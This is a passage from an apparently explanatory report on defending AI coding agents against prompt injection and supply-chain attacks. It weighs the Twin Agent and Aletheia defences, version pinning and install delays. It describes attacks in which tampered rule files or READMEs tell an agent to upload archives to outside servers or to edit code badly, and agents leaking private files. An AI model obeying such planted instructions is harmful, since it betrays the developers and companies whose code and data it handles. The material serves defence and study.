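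If each attempt has roughly a 5% chance of success, 55 failures in a row would be slightly lucky for the defender but not surprising. At that rate, an attacker who could submit 20 such reports would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee, and they found that longer hints make the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

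Twin Agent also protects less of a coding agent's input than its results might suggest. In the bug-fixing test, only the bug report counted as untrusted. The acting agent read the repository directly, so a tampered README or rule file would have bypassed the 100-character limit. The design suits maintainers who control their project's files and worry about issues filed by strangers, but it would do much less for a developer who has just downloaded an unfamiliar project.

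### Testing whether a rule file needs what it asks for

A developer could inspect a project's rule files before using them. Searching the files for suspicious operations raises many false alarms, because legitimate rules also include instructions to run programs and contact servers. More usefully, *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agent can finish its task without a permission that the file requests.

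In their example, a developer wants a function renamed, and the project's rule file says to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia handles this as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule file into separate permissions, here to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, and tests check the renamed function.
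3. Aletheia restores the project and repeats the task three times, with a different permission missing each time. The agent still reads the same rule file.
4. If the function passes its tests without a permission, the task did not need it, and Aletheia flags the file.

The method does not have to judge whether an instruction sounds malicious, so polite or technical wording gives an attacker no advantage at that stage. It caught all 314 attacks from AIShellJack and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless rule files (3.5%). On average, checking a file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

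Three errors in 85 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%, and even at 3.5%, false alarms can outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a developer community checks 1,000 shared rule files, five of which are malicious. If Aletheia did as well as in the trial, it would flag all five, along with about 35 harmless files. Someone would have to read about 40 files to find the five attacks, which is manageable and far fewer than 1,000.

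The perfect detection rate was measured on attacks that suit the method. AIShellJack's instructions are for actions unrelated to the user's request, and they all follow one template. An attack that uses only permissions the task requires would give Aletheia nothing to remove. The Rules File Backdoor is an example, since the agent needs to edit code to do its job and the attack makes it do so badly. Aletheia also requires tests written independently of the rule file, in an environment the developer trusts. Otherwise an attacker could define the harmful step as part of the task.

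### Tokens, pinned versions and waiting

Some older controls have nothing to do with language models, and the incidents give an idea of what they would have changed.

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. The attacker who released the unauthorised version of Cline used a token that staff believed they had deleted days earlier. A token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then, but it would not have stopped an attacker who acted while the job was running. TanStack's attackers abused trusted publishing, which already relies on short-lived credentials. A token's permissions matter at least as much as its lifetime, because an agent can misuse it within seconds.

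Projects can pin packages to an exact version, as marketplaces do with plugins, so that a new release isn't installed unnoticed. Projects that had pinned an earlier version of Nx would not have installed the malicious one until they updated. Pinning doesn't help when an agent first chooses a package, because it may pick an invented name that an attacker has registered. Pinning also works only if the software checks the pin, as Plugin4Shell showed.

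Waiting before installing new releases gives other people time to find malware. The malicious Nx versions were available for four hours and Cline's unauthorised release for about eight, so a one-day delay would have avoided both. Malware could still be found if everyone waited, contrary to the usual objection, because scanners examine packages without waiting for users to install them. StepSecurity's system flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. However, a subtler attack could go undetected for longer than any reasonable delay.

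The greater drawback of waiting is that it also delays fixes. A developer who holds back every update for a week stays exposed to flaws like GitSpawn for a week after the vendor has corrected them. Security updates therefore need an exception, and someone has to decide which releases qualify.

### When the task needs the permission

Restrictions work best on permissions that an agent can do without, such as a triage agent's access to private code. When a task and an attack need the same permission, a restriction either allows both or blocks both. Read-only mode, for example, reduced harmful effects from 8.3% to 0.8%, but useful work fell by 34 points because nearly all the checks the agent no longer passed required it to change something.

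Suppose an agent answers issues in public and can also read the company's private files. Attackers make 500 attempts to obtain a file and 500 to make the agent give other users misleading advice, and the model follows 4% of each. The result is 20 leaked files and 20 misleading answers. Removing the agent's access to the private files prevents all the leaks, however the attackers word their requests, but none of the misleading answers. If the agent keeps its access but uses a model that follows only 1% of the attempts, five files leak and five answers are misleading. The company would want to remove the access first, since doing so has no drawback if the agent never needed the files, and would still have to rely on the model, or on a person who checks the answers, to stop misleading advice.
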